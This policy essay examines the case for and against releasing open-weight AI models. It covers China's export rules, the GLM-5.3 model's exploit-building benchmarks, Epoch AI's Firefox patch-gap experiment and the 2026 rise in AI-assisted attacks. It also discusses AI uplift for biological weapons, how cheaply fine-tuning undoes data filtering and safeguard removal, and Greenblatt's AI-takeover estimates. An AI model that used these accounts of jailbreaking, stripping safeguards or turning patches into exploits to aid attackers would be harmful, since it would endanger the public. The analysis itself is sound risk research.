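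China has not committed to releasing all its AI models. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for both openness in AI and "security and controllability". In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) reads this as China's familiar policy of insisting on both development and security, even when they conflict. In August, he thought Beijing had not decided how to balance them.

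On 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. This is almost the reverse of the American order in June, which targeted foreigners' use of models that stayed on the developer's machines.

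The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or research papers, so it would not affect models such as GLM-5.2. New open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim of the draft was to prevent misuse. Officials could treat the simplified process as a formality, use it to stop a dangerous model before publication, or use it mainly to keep valuable technology from foreign competitors. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* adds that, until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

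International agreements have so far not addressed the decision to publish. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The Call may improve warnings about attacks, but Google and Meta did not sign it, and neither did the United States or China, the two countries whose restraint would matter most.

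American and Chinese experts have discussed misuse of AI by terrorists, criminals and other non-state groups in an unofficial dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays from that dialogue, Kyle Chan proposes that the two countries agree on safety guidelines, share information about people who try to misuse models and set up emergency hotlines. A hotline could help if, for example, a criminal group disguised an attack on one country as the work of the other. Common guidelines would prevent what Chan calls "safety arbitrage", in which malicious users look for the model with the fewest restrictions.

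Guidelines on what models should refuse would work for closed services, but people can remove refusals from open weights. To lengthen the lag, the two countries would also have to agree on which abilities developers must not publish. They have some reason to do so, because a third party could attack either of them. In the same collection, the Chinese scholar Qi Haotian suggests starting with small, specific measures and opposes broad limits on the spread of AI, which he fears would hold back poorer countries. A ban that covered only a few extreme abilities would be easier to reconcile with that concern.

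Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings warns that inspectors would find AI harder to monitor than nuclear technology. That is true of secret development, but a public release is easy to detect. If a Chinese or American company posted a model banned by an agreement between the two countries, the other government could download it the same day. It could then complain or retaliate, but it could not undo the release. A government could also let a model's weights leak and blame a thief, and it would be much harder to prove that the leak was deliberate.

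Zheng Lefeng, another contributor, thinks that cooperation between China and the United States is necessary but not sufficient, and wants the two countries to agree on limits for AI and then extend them through the United Nations. In the example with three developers, the ban by China and the United States would stop working after 18 months, when the developer in the third country caught up. As costs fall, developers in more countries will be able to catch up, and each of those countries would have to join the ban. Official talks between China and the United States have moved slowly. Their first formal dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, produced no substantive result, although their presidents agreed later that year that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.

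## Did open release lead to more cyberattacks in 2026?

GLM-5.3 was the first open-weight model to come close to Claude Mythos Preview at building cyberattacks, and no international agreement covered it. Its release is the closest thing so far to a test of what happens when everyone gets a capability that a developer tried to limit to a few. But the effect of the release is hard to isolate, because other developers released models in the same months and attackers could also buy illicit access to closed ones.

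### A two-week delay

On 14 August, Z.ai warned that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. Meanwhile, it let selected security partners use the model in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai was also selling access through its coding subscriptions and its own service, so paying customers could use the model before the weights were public.

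According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from post-training, the later stage in which a developer trains a model on particular tasks. Z.ai rewarded the model for finding flaws in practice environments, and the model's ability to build attacks grew even faster than its ability to find flaws.

GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, so holding back GLM-5.3 could not stop a well-funded group with similar training methods from starting with those weights and perhaps reaching a similar result. A regulator who tested GLM-5.2 in June would also have learned little about what two months of further training could add.

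Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on Hugging Face on 28 August. The licence allows anyone to run, fine-tune and commercially use the model, according to 凤凰网's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). Only organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue must pass a security review before offering the model to others as a service. Companies that large are probably the most likely to watch for misuse anyway. Smaller companies can host the model without a review, even if they don't vet their customers.

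GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) puts the minimum hardware requirement at 217 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary laptop has. Still, by early September Hugging Face had counted 410,074 downloads, though many were probably repeats, and other people had posted 37 compressed versions.

Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after release. It argued that defenders needed "an open shield". Greg Brockman of OpenAI had welcomed "more models" in July, but on 17 August he warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

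### How close did it come to the restricted model?

Z.ai published these results with the model:

| Test | GLM-5.2 (June) | GLM-5.3 (August) | GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: find known flaws and trigger them, 1,507 tasks | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.6% |
| ExploitGym: build working attacks, 869 tasks, six hours each | 39 tasks | 130 tasks | 293 tasks |
| ExploitBench: progress towards full attacks on 41 browser flaws | 24.4% | 54.4% | 76.5% |

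GLM-5.3 was as good as the best closed models at finding flaws but much worse at building attacks that exploit them. Finding flaws helps both defenders and attackers, while finished attacks are mainly useful to attackers.

CAISI had measured 57% for Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, less than three percentage points above Z.ai's figure for GLM-5.3. The two sets of results seem comparable, because Z.ai's figures for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 match CAISI's published ones.

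Anthropic's own tests gave a similar result. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 29 September 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete browser exploits, which are working attacks on software flaws, in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. A difference of six could easily be chance, so by this measure the open model had practically caught up with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted in April. It was still behind the closed models of August.

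Fasano and colleagues also tried simple techniques for bypassing the models' safeguards in simulated attacks. These worked between 64% and 100% of the time on GLM-5.3 and never on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers concluded that the release of GLM-5.3 significantly increased the abilities available to malicious actors, though they accepted that defenders could benefit too.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it benefits commercially from a finding that Z.ai's safeguards are weak. It had also accused Z.ai of trying to copy its models. Z.ai had a reason to exaggerate too, since a high score attracts customers. The two companies' agreement about the model's strength is therefore weaker evidence than the tests by outsiders.

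CAISI reported on 17 September that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. That supports Anthropic's claim that the release was a real advance, but a ranking among open models does not show that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview. On 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute reported that the model's ability to write attack code was more than double its predecessor's (日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026)). Z.ai's own ExploitBench scores show about the same increase.

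The security company Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could carry out whole operations, using 13 scenarios based on real incidents. In each, the model had to choose a route through a simulated network, complete steps that depended on one another and recover from failures. It completed three of the 13 at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, and never refused. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that closed models had begun to show this kind of progress with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

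In a separate test, Irregular's researchers planted flaws in well-known open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code the model had memorised from its training data contributed to about 80% of the successful runs they examined. Remembering the original program helps a model spot what the researchers changed, but gives no such help with flaws that were there from the start. Tests like this can therefore overstate how many new flaws a model would find. The comparison with closed models may still be fair, since Irregular had seen them use memorised code too.

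### Attacking a browser before the repair arrives

The most realistic experiment concerned the patch gap, the time between a developer publishing a fix in a program's public code and users receiving the update. A published fix can reveal the flaw it repairs, but turning that information into a working attack used to take a lot of time and expertise. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this work.

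Ament and colleagues gave the model only information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. It produced a working attack on each of the six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack would have let the attacker read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. The model had up to 48 hours per version, and its fastest success took 12 hours. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. None of the companies that supplied the model blocked the work, though the researchers had described it as a security exercise.

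The researchers spent more than $100,000 to reach that point, partly because they had to build a realistic offline copy of the environment and run preliminary tests. A real attacker would not need all of that, but one starting from nothing would still spend more than $1,000. That figure is closer to the cost for someone who gets a working set-up from somebody else. The researchers spent about another $100,000 trying the same approach against Google's Chrome, and it failed.

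The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also depended on a second, unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, Firefox's developer, which fixed it on 27 October. The researchers showed that anyone could now buy an ability that had recently required rare experts or restricted models, but they make no claim about whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

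### What people had predicted

In April, several people predicted what would happen if criminals obtained something like Mythos Preview. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, said on 10 April that it "would be an actual disaster". Mowshowitz wrote that attackers would be able to break into almost all software and that "it would be chaos". Anthropic was more careful, warning in its announcement that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe".

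*Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) forecast on 28 April that attackers would exploit more known but unrepaired flaws in common software over the following months, raising the risk of data breaches and large disruptions to services.

By June, some of the concern had shifted to open models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported researchers' fears that GLM-5.2 would make advanced hacking much cheaper. Saxe argued that no single task limits cybercrime, because criminals already buy stolen access, tools and payment services from one another. He expected private AI agents to speed up many parts of that business at once. His reasoning suggests a broad increase in ordinary crime more than one spectacular attack.

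Nathan Lambert thought the most alarming predictions were proving wrong. In early October, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, he wrote that the model had crossed the threshold set by Mythos Preview and that there was little public evidence that much had changed. He also argued that if Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought incidents would have increased, but that risk would have accelerated rather than jumped suddenly.

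The claim about April does not follow from what happened in September. By the time GLM-5.3's weights came out, defenders with access to Mythos Preview had had nearly five months to fix flaws in important software. Attackers who had obtained Mythos Preview in April would have found many of those flaws unfixed. The quiet September followed a delayed release, so it may even be evidence that the delay worked.

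Within weeks, September no longer seemed typical of the autumn. Developers disclosed so many critical software flaws in late October, including in the code-hosting platform GitLab, that people began to call the month "Black October". The cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars.

On 30 October, Lambert (2026) revisited his argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He largely stood by it but wrote that he was "nervous about it" and was not a security expert. He conceded that "fine" was a poor word for an expensive and turbulent change in how the industry maintains software, and that he should have given more credit to people in AI safety who had described the danger reasonably. He now distinguished between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure failing, and thought only the first had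 happened.

Lambert was also cautious about the Binance theft, since the cryptocurrency industry had a long history of large hacks before AI could help with them.

### The rise in attacks

On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The NCSC said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not of a new kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

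Reported breaches rose more sharply in Japan. Its privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble*. In the spring it received fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than seven a day. Investigators think many of the breaches involved AI. But there can be more reports than break-ins, because if an attacker breaks into one company that stores data for a hundred others, all of them may have to report it. Some of the October reports may also concern earlier intrusions.

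On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October (Newsweek, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*). This is closer to the danger people feared in April, because critical infrastructure includes power and water systems. But the warning concerns attempts, and an attacker trying to enter a power company's network is still several steps from cutting off electricity.

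These sources make it very likely that attacks increased, but none describes anything near tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Even a theft of several billion dollars from Binance would be a small fraction of that amount.

The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence that the danger was small, because only 99 days passed between the release of GLM-5.3's weights and the FBI's warning. Even if the release had created a 50% chance of a catastrophe per year, spread evenly over time, there would have been an 83% chance of seeing none in those 99 days. The absence is stronger evidence against predictions of immediate disaster. EternalBlue, the hacking tool that the National Security Agency lost, caused worldwide damage within a month of its publication.

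### How much of the rise came from open models?

The NCSC's report is the best evidence that open weights contributed, because it lists cheap open models among the tools attackers used. It also lists resold access to closed models, so keeping every model closed would not have stopped all of these attackers. Anthropic's cases from earlier in 2026 showed criminals and state-backed groups using closed services for weeks.

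Suppose, using invented figures, that attackers used open models in 60 of 100 additional attacks and resold closed models in the other 40. If half of the 60 would otherwise have been carried out with resold access, open release caused only 30 additional attacks. Similarly, shutting down every reseller would not prevent all of the other 40, because some of those attackers would download an open model instead. Closing only one route therefore prevents fewer attacks than the number that used it.

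The counts that companies publish also understate the use of open models, because developers have no logs when attackers run a model privately. Investigators may have to guess which model was used from the speed and style of the attack. In August, before GLM-5.3's weights were available, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government. But the software around an agent can be open source even when the model is closed, so this finding doesn't show that the attackers used an open model.

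It is even harder to blame GLM-5.3 in particular. It differed from GLM-5.2 in its skill at building attacks on hard targets such as browsers. The NCSC thought good security practice would have stopped nearly everything it saw, but such practice gives only limited protection against attacks on flaws that have no fix yet. Most attackers therefore seem to have been using familiar methods, such as exploiting old flaws or weak passwords, but faster. Weaker open models could have helped with much of that. This fits Saxe's June argument and Chmura's forecast better than the idea that the August release transformed the threat.

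GLM-5.3's effect may also come later. Criminals need time to learn what a new model can do and build tools around it, as the six-figure sum Epoch AI spent on research suggests. The NCSC could report only attacks that someone had detected, and attacks by careful spies with a new browser exploit would be among the last to be detected.

The flaws disclosed in October should be counted separately from attacks. Defenders often find, report and help repair the flaws that are disclosed, so a rise in disclosures can mean that software is becoming safer. For example, Z.ai published a list of 2,436 flaws in 269 projects that it credited its GLM models with finding, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026).

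But disclosures can also lead to break-ins. Attackers can use each published repair to work out where the flaw is, and Epoch AI's experiment shows how quickly an open model can use that information. If defenders with a closed model find 1,000 flaws and publish the repairs, attackers with an open model have 1,000 new leads until users install the updates. The defenders' closed model, the attackers' open model and the slow updates would all be causes of a resulting break-in, so attributing a percentage of it to any one of them would not be very meaningful.

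Open models probably led to more attacks in 2026, since the NCSC saw attackers using them, and some of those attackers would not have had access to a closed service or would not have risked using one. Nobody has shown whether open models account for a tenth of the rise or most of it.

### Evidence that could identify the cause

Investigators could learn much more if they recorded the same few facts about every serious break-in:

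| What to record or compare | Result that would point to open models | Result that would point elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The model used in a random sample of break-ins | Attackers mostly ran open models and had no access to closed ones | Attackers mostly used stolen keys or resellers |
| The date when each intrusion began | The rise starts soon after an open release | The rise starts earlier, or soon after a closed model comes out |
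| Attacks on new flaws in Firefox and Chrome | Firefox attacks rise much more than Chrome attacks | Both rise equally, or neither does |
| Attacks before and after police shut down a large reseller | Attacks continue at the same rate | Attacks fall and stay lower |

The sample has to be random because companies and agencies usually publicise unusual cases. Police could identify the model from files on seized servers, and developers of closed models could check whether their own logs match the time and target of an attack. Hosting companies could report how often they suspend customers for using each open model in attacks. Many victims would keep quiet without some assurance that the details would stay confidential.

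The browser comparison relies on Epoch AI's finding that GLM-5.3 could attack Firefox but, as far as Ament and colleagues could tell, not Chrome. If criminals were using it in the same way, Firefox users should have suffered more new attacks after 28 August than before, while Chrome users should have seen little change. Attackers with a stronger closed model might succeed against both. The comparison is imperfect because Chrome has many more users, which makes it a more attractive target, and because both browsers have since moved to weekly updates.

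Shutting down a reseller would test whether attackers depend on resold access. If attacks continued at the same rate, the attackers might never have depended on it, or they might have moved to an open model within days. To tell which, investigators would need to know what the reseller's former customers did next. Police could identify some of them from the reseller's payment records.

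## Does the answer change for biological weapons?

Companies could repair their software and restore their systems after the costly cyberattacks of autumn 2026, but nobody can recall a contagious disease once it has spread. The risk of biological weapons is therefore a stronger reason than the risk of hacking to withhold a model, as long as the model would help someone make such a weapon. The evidence on whether models help is mixed. They beat experts on written tests, but novices who used them in a laboratory did little better than novices with only the internet.

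### Why cybersecurity is a poor guide

The argument that a widely available model helps defenders as much as attackers is weaker for biological weapons, because a vaccine takes longer to produce than a software patch. A software company can often write a patch within days. Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, and well over a million people died in that time. AI may speed up the design of a vaccine, but manufacturers still have to test it on people and produce billions of doses.

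| | Cyberattack | Contagious biological weapon |
|---|---|---|
| What does an attacker need? | A computer and an internet connection | A laboratory, materials and practical skill |
| How soon does a failed attempt teach the attacker something? | Minutes or hours | Days or weeks |
| How long does a remedy take? | Days or weeks for a patch, longer for everyone to install it | Months for a vaccine |
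| How much harm can one success do? | Usually limited to systems that share a weakness | Potentially millions of deaths |
| How many past attacks can researchers study? | Thousands | Very few |

The physical work keeps the number of capable attackers small. Many of those who try would produce something that does not spread from person to person, like the anthrax in the 2001 letters, which killed five people. But stopping most attackers is less reassuring when one success could start a pandemic.

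With so few past attacks to study, researchers rely on tests and trials.

### Novices in a laboratory

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). These were written questions, and a person can know what should happen in an experiment without being able to carry it out.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such knowledge helps people do laboratory work. The research organisation Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that modelled parts of producing a virus, using harmless substitutes. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block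 dangerous requests.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), though the AI group got further through most of the procedures. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes no benefit. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

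The trial is better at ruling out a huge effect than a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. So few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants also received a laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and were never asked to combine the tasks into one project.

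*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that some participants failed because they had not used materials and methods that could have worked. Many people had taken the result as proof that AI cannot replace hands-on skill. For the paper, researchers from RAND and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio read the participants' conversations with the models. In one task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but only 29 had used a combination of materials and methods that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 succeeded, so the success rate at the manual part was about 41%, not the 21% obtained by counting all 56.

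The models in the trial often gave wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. A repeat of the trial might therefore find a larger effect, but no published trial of that size has tested the newer models.

The results are already different for tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology tasks that needed no laboratory. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate. AI seems to help most with planning and analysis, so the physical work is a growing share of what still stops a novice.

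### What trained people might gain

There is less evidence on people with training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes an OpenAI study of 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates, in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild benefit that could have been due to chance. GPT-4 is now several generations old. The review suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask precise questions and recognise bad answers.

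How much AI helps trained people matters more than how much it helps the average novice. A novice who becomes 1.4 times as likely to succeed at one task may still have almost no chance of completing a weapon, while a trained person may lack only one or two pieces of knowledge. Most trained people have no wish to cause harm, but the FBI's suspect in the 2001 anthrax attacks was a senior scientist.

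The models have kept improving. In April 2026, SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release and found that it exceeded every human expert score on SecureBio's knowledge tests, although its results on longer practical tasks were less conclusive. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that governments should not count on attackers' inexperience, since the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. That is a reason to keep other barriers in place, but it does not establish how many inexperienced people would succeed.

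### Open models are past the expert mark

Reflection AI, an American company, tested its model Beam and 12 others on 100 questions about laboratory work with human pathogens before publishing Beam's weights. Every model scored between 48% and 61% (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). SecureBio, which wrote the test, reports that a score of 31% is enough to beat the median expert answering questions in their own field.

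The models differed much more in what they would refuse. Beam refused 65% of high-risk biology requests and the best model refused 77%, but ten of the 13 refused 36% or fewer. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers 52 open and closed models, the most cautious of which refused almost every dangerous request. But anyone can remove the refusals from an open-weight model.

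Reflection AI also ran a trial in which 20 people without scientific training had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, with no laboratory work. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. Nine people in the Beam group and eight in the Kimi K3 group scored zero. One person in the Kimi K3 group scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined total.

The company concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The trial cannot establish that, because no group worked without AI and the participants used a pre-launch version of Beam rather than a copy with its refusals removed. The median score of zero does not rule out danger either, because a model could still help one person in ten a great deal. However, one high score among ten people could easily reflect that person's own ability.

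Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited" mainly because other open-weight models were already about as capable. The rating reflects the risk Beam adds, not the total risk from such models. In cybersecurity, defenders can reduce the total risk by fixing the flaws that existing models find, but they have fewer quick fixes in biology.

### Taking viruses out of the training data

Scientists also use biological design models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of text, to develop medicines and study mutations. The researchers who build these models usually publish the weights. Epoch AI found documented safeguards for only 1.4% of these models, compared with 95% of leading language models.

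The main safeguard is to leave dangerous viruses out of the training data. The makers of Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA, excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) found that brief fine-tuning restored part of the missing ability. What the model learned from some viruses carried over easily to close relatives but much less well to distant ones.

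Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), working with the UK AI Security Institute, made a cleaner comparison in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* by training matching models with and without viral proteins. The filtered models were worse at predictions about viruses and about as good at other predictions, and the effect grew with model size. But fine-tuning on the missing data recovered the lost performance for less than $80 of computing, even in the largest model.

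Data filtering had seemed more robust in the language models that O'Brien and colleagues trained, which resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. Maiwald and colleagues calculate that such a fine-tuning attack would cost about $50 if the attacker already had a suitable dataset. Most of the relevant protein data is public.

Attackers also now need less expertise. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that a non-expert used an AI coding agent to undo Evo 2's safeguard in a weekend, and the agent never refused. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models as agents. All seven could identify suitable biological tools, and the agents could operate some of them, but not reliably. Closed models often refused tasks involving viruses, so an attacker would have a reason to prefer an open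 one.

None of these studies measured the ability to cause harm. GovAI thinks the risk from a modified Evo 2 is probably low, because better biological models are already public. NTI (2026), a security non-profit, reports that such models are still poor at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may need to control access to the models or to the data. Their results suggest that controlling data could help, since models did not learn much about a family of viruses from other families. This would work best for data that scientists have not yet published.

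### A trade between two kinds of catastrophe

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considers open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make bioweapons. He estimates that releasing such models would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. Most years would have no such deaths, but there would be a small chance of a pandemic that killed millions.

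Greenblatt starts from COVID-19, which he says killed about 30 million people, and thinks the models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of exactly 0.1 percentage points would give 30,000 expected deaths. Reaching 100,000 would require an increase of about 0.33 points or a pandemic more than three times as deadly. He expects a few extreme outcomes to account for most of the total, and he fears that one well-publicised attack might inspire others, but he does not show how these bring the figure to 100,000.

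If each life is valued at $1 million to $10 million, the yearly damage would be $100 billion to $1 trillion. He doubts that the ordinary benefits of openness are that large, so if he considered only those benefits, he would count the release as harmful.

Greenblatt still thinks the benefits of open weights probably outweigh the deaths they would cause, because they could help reduce the danger from much more powerful AI later. He puts the chance that AI systems escape human control and take over at roughly 30%, and expects takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average. Open weights let safety researchers outside the companies retrain a model, study it without refusals and examine its internal workings. They also make the public more aware of what AI can do, which might help prevent a coup too.

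He still would not campaign for release, which he describes as a "large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain, but he would not campaign against it either. He thinks a company that made the choice alone would be acting aggressively, which is the unilateralist's problem again with much higher stakes.

### Which estimates decide the matter?

With eight billion people alive, an average loss of 20% means 1.6 billion expected deaths. Each year of openness would have to remove only a tiny share of that danger to make up for the biological deaths:

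| Case | Expected biological deaths a year | Expected deaths from the larger danger | Share of the larger danger that a year of openness must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's estimates | 100,000 | 1.6 billion | 1 in 16,000 |
| Bioweapons ten times as deadly | 1 million | 1.6 billion | 1 in 1,600 |
| Average loss of 1% of humanity, not 20% | 100,000 | 80 million | 1 in 800 |
| Both changes | 1 million | 80 million | 1 in 80 |

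The conclusion therefore holds even if the biological estimate is far off, but only if open weights reduce the risk of AI takeover on balance. Open weights may also help more people advance AI or spread strong models to reckless states, and if those effects are larger, release increases both biological risk and takeover risk. Greenblatt acknowledges some of these drawbacks but does not work out how large they are. Someone who thinks AI takeover is very unlikely has even less reason to accept more biological risk in exchange for less takeover risk.

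Readers of Greenblatt's essay also questioned the benefits. One had found little sign that safety researchers used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models, and argued that smaller, less dangerous models provided most of the value. Greenblatt replied that researchers did use fairly large models and would probably use bigger ones, but agreed that the benefit was uncertain. He also says that open weights would matter much less if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models. Companies could do that without releasing the weights.

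Forecasters offer a partial check on his biological estimate. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they associated a fivefold benefit in a future laboratory trial with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Longterm Wiki's *Bioweapons*, a secondary summary, reports that experts put the starting risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3% a year. Doubling that risk would add 90,000 expected deaths a year if each epidemic killed as many people as COVID-19.

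That is close to Greenblatt's total, but many epidemics would be smaller, and the 2025 trial found much less than a fivefold benefit. His estimate seems high for the models in that trial and more plausible for a model that gives much better advice.

Two of his conditions have changed since he wrote. He compared release with a world in which no open-weight model had such abilities. If one of today's 13 already has them, releasing another of equal strength would cause fewer additional deaths but also give researchers less that is new. He also thought open release would probably become harmful once models could speed up AI research by about half. METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research uses a different measure, but it suggests that closed models may already have reached that threshold. With a lag of about six months, open models could reach it in 2027, and his argument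 would then favour restriction.

### Barriers outside the model

Companies that make DNA to order can check both the sequence and the customer. Greenblatt thinks that much better screening could remove most of the risk from models that merely help amateurs. Longterm Wiki reports that updated screening software catches 97% of threats, but this figure measures test sequences caught rather than attackers stopped, and it applies only to companies that screen. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, sees gaps in DNA screening and in American rules for risky research. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Bench*, report that AI agents beat the median expert on a test related to evading screening, so screeners will have to keep improving.

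The other barriers work later. Early detection, for example by testing waste water for unusual genetic material, gives health services more time to respond. Stockpiled masks and medicines protect people while scientists develop a vaccine. Neither stops an attack, but both also help against natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents.

| Measure | Whom or what it affects most | How far it reduces the need to restrict models |
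|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders and customers | Amateurs who must buy what they need | A great deal for now, if nearly all suppliers take part |
| Control of unpublished biological data | People who want to retrain a design model | Somewhat, for new data only |
| Early detection | The number of people infected before a response | Moderately, if authorities act on the warning |
| Stockpiles | Deaths before a vaccine arrives | Moderately, depending on the disease and the supply |

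Suppose Greenblatt's figure of 100,000 expected deaths a year is right. He thinks filtering a language model's data might cut the risk by half or more. If filtering cut it by half, screening removed 60% of what was left, and detection and stockpiles halved the deaths in each outbreak, 10,000 expected deaths a year would remain. I made up the figures for screening and for detection and stockpiles. The true number would probably be higher, because someone who can defeat one barrier is more likely to defeat the next. But the biological risk would give a regulator a much weaker reason to withhold a useful model than it did before those defences existed.

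A country may need years to build these defences, so governments would have to use any delay in a model's release to require screening and fill the stockpiles.

Different attackers also call for different measures. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis with nine layers of defence. According to that analysis, governments can block a lone attacker by cutting off information and materials, but must rely mostly on deterrence against a state. A state with its own laboratories, as the Soviet Union had, has little need for a public model or a commercial DNA supplier.

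Greenblatt expects screening to protect much less once AI can help develop new bioweapons, and he thinks open models would then be much more dangerous. Detection that does not depend on a list of known diseases would keep more of its value, as would masks and clean indoor air, which can protect against an airborne virus nobody has seen before.

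## Do defenders gain more from restricted access or from wide access?

Restricting a dangerous model helps only if people use the delay to build defences. In 2026, Anthropic gave its strongest hacking model to selected defenders first, so that they would have time to secure software. They found flaws much faster than anyone could repair them, and most organisations that needed protection never had access to the model.

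### Buying time

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between when a dangerous ability first appears in the best models and when it becomes widely available. During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

Toner accepts that AI could help people carry out catastrophic attacks and that some people would try, but she thinks permanent nonproliferation is the wrong goal. A government can keep track of the most advanced systems because few organisations can afford to build them. It is much harder to keep a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, away from everyone permanently, because that ability gets cheaper every year. Toner imagines a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium.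 Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

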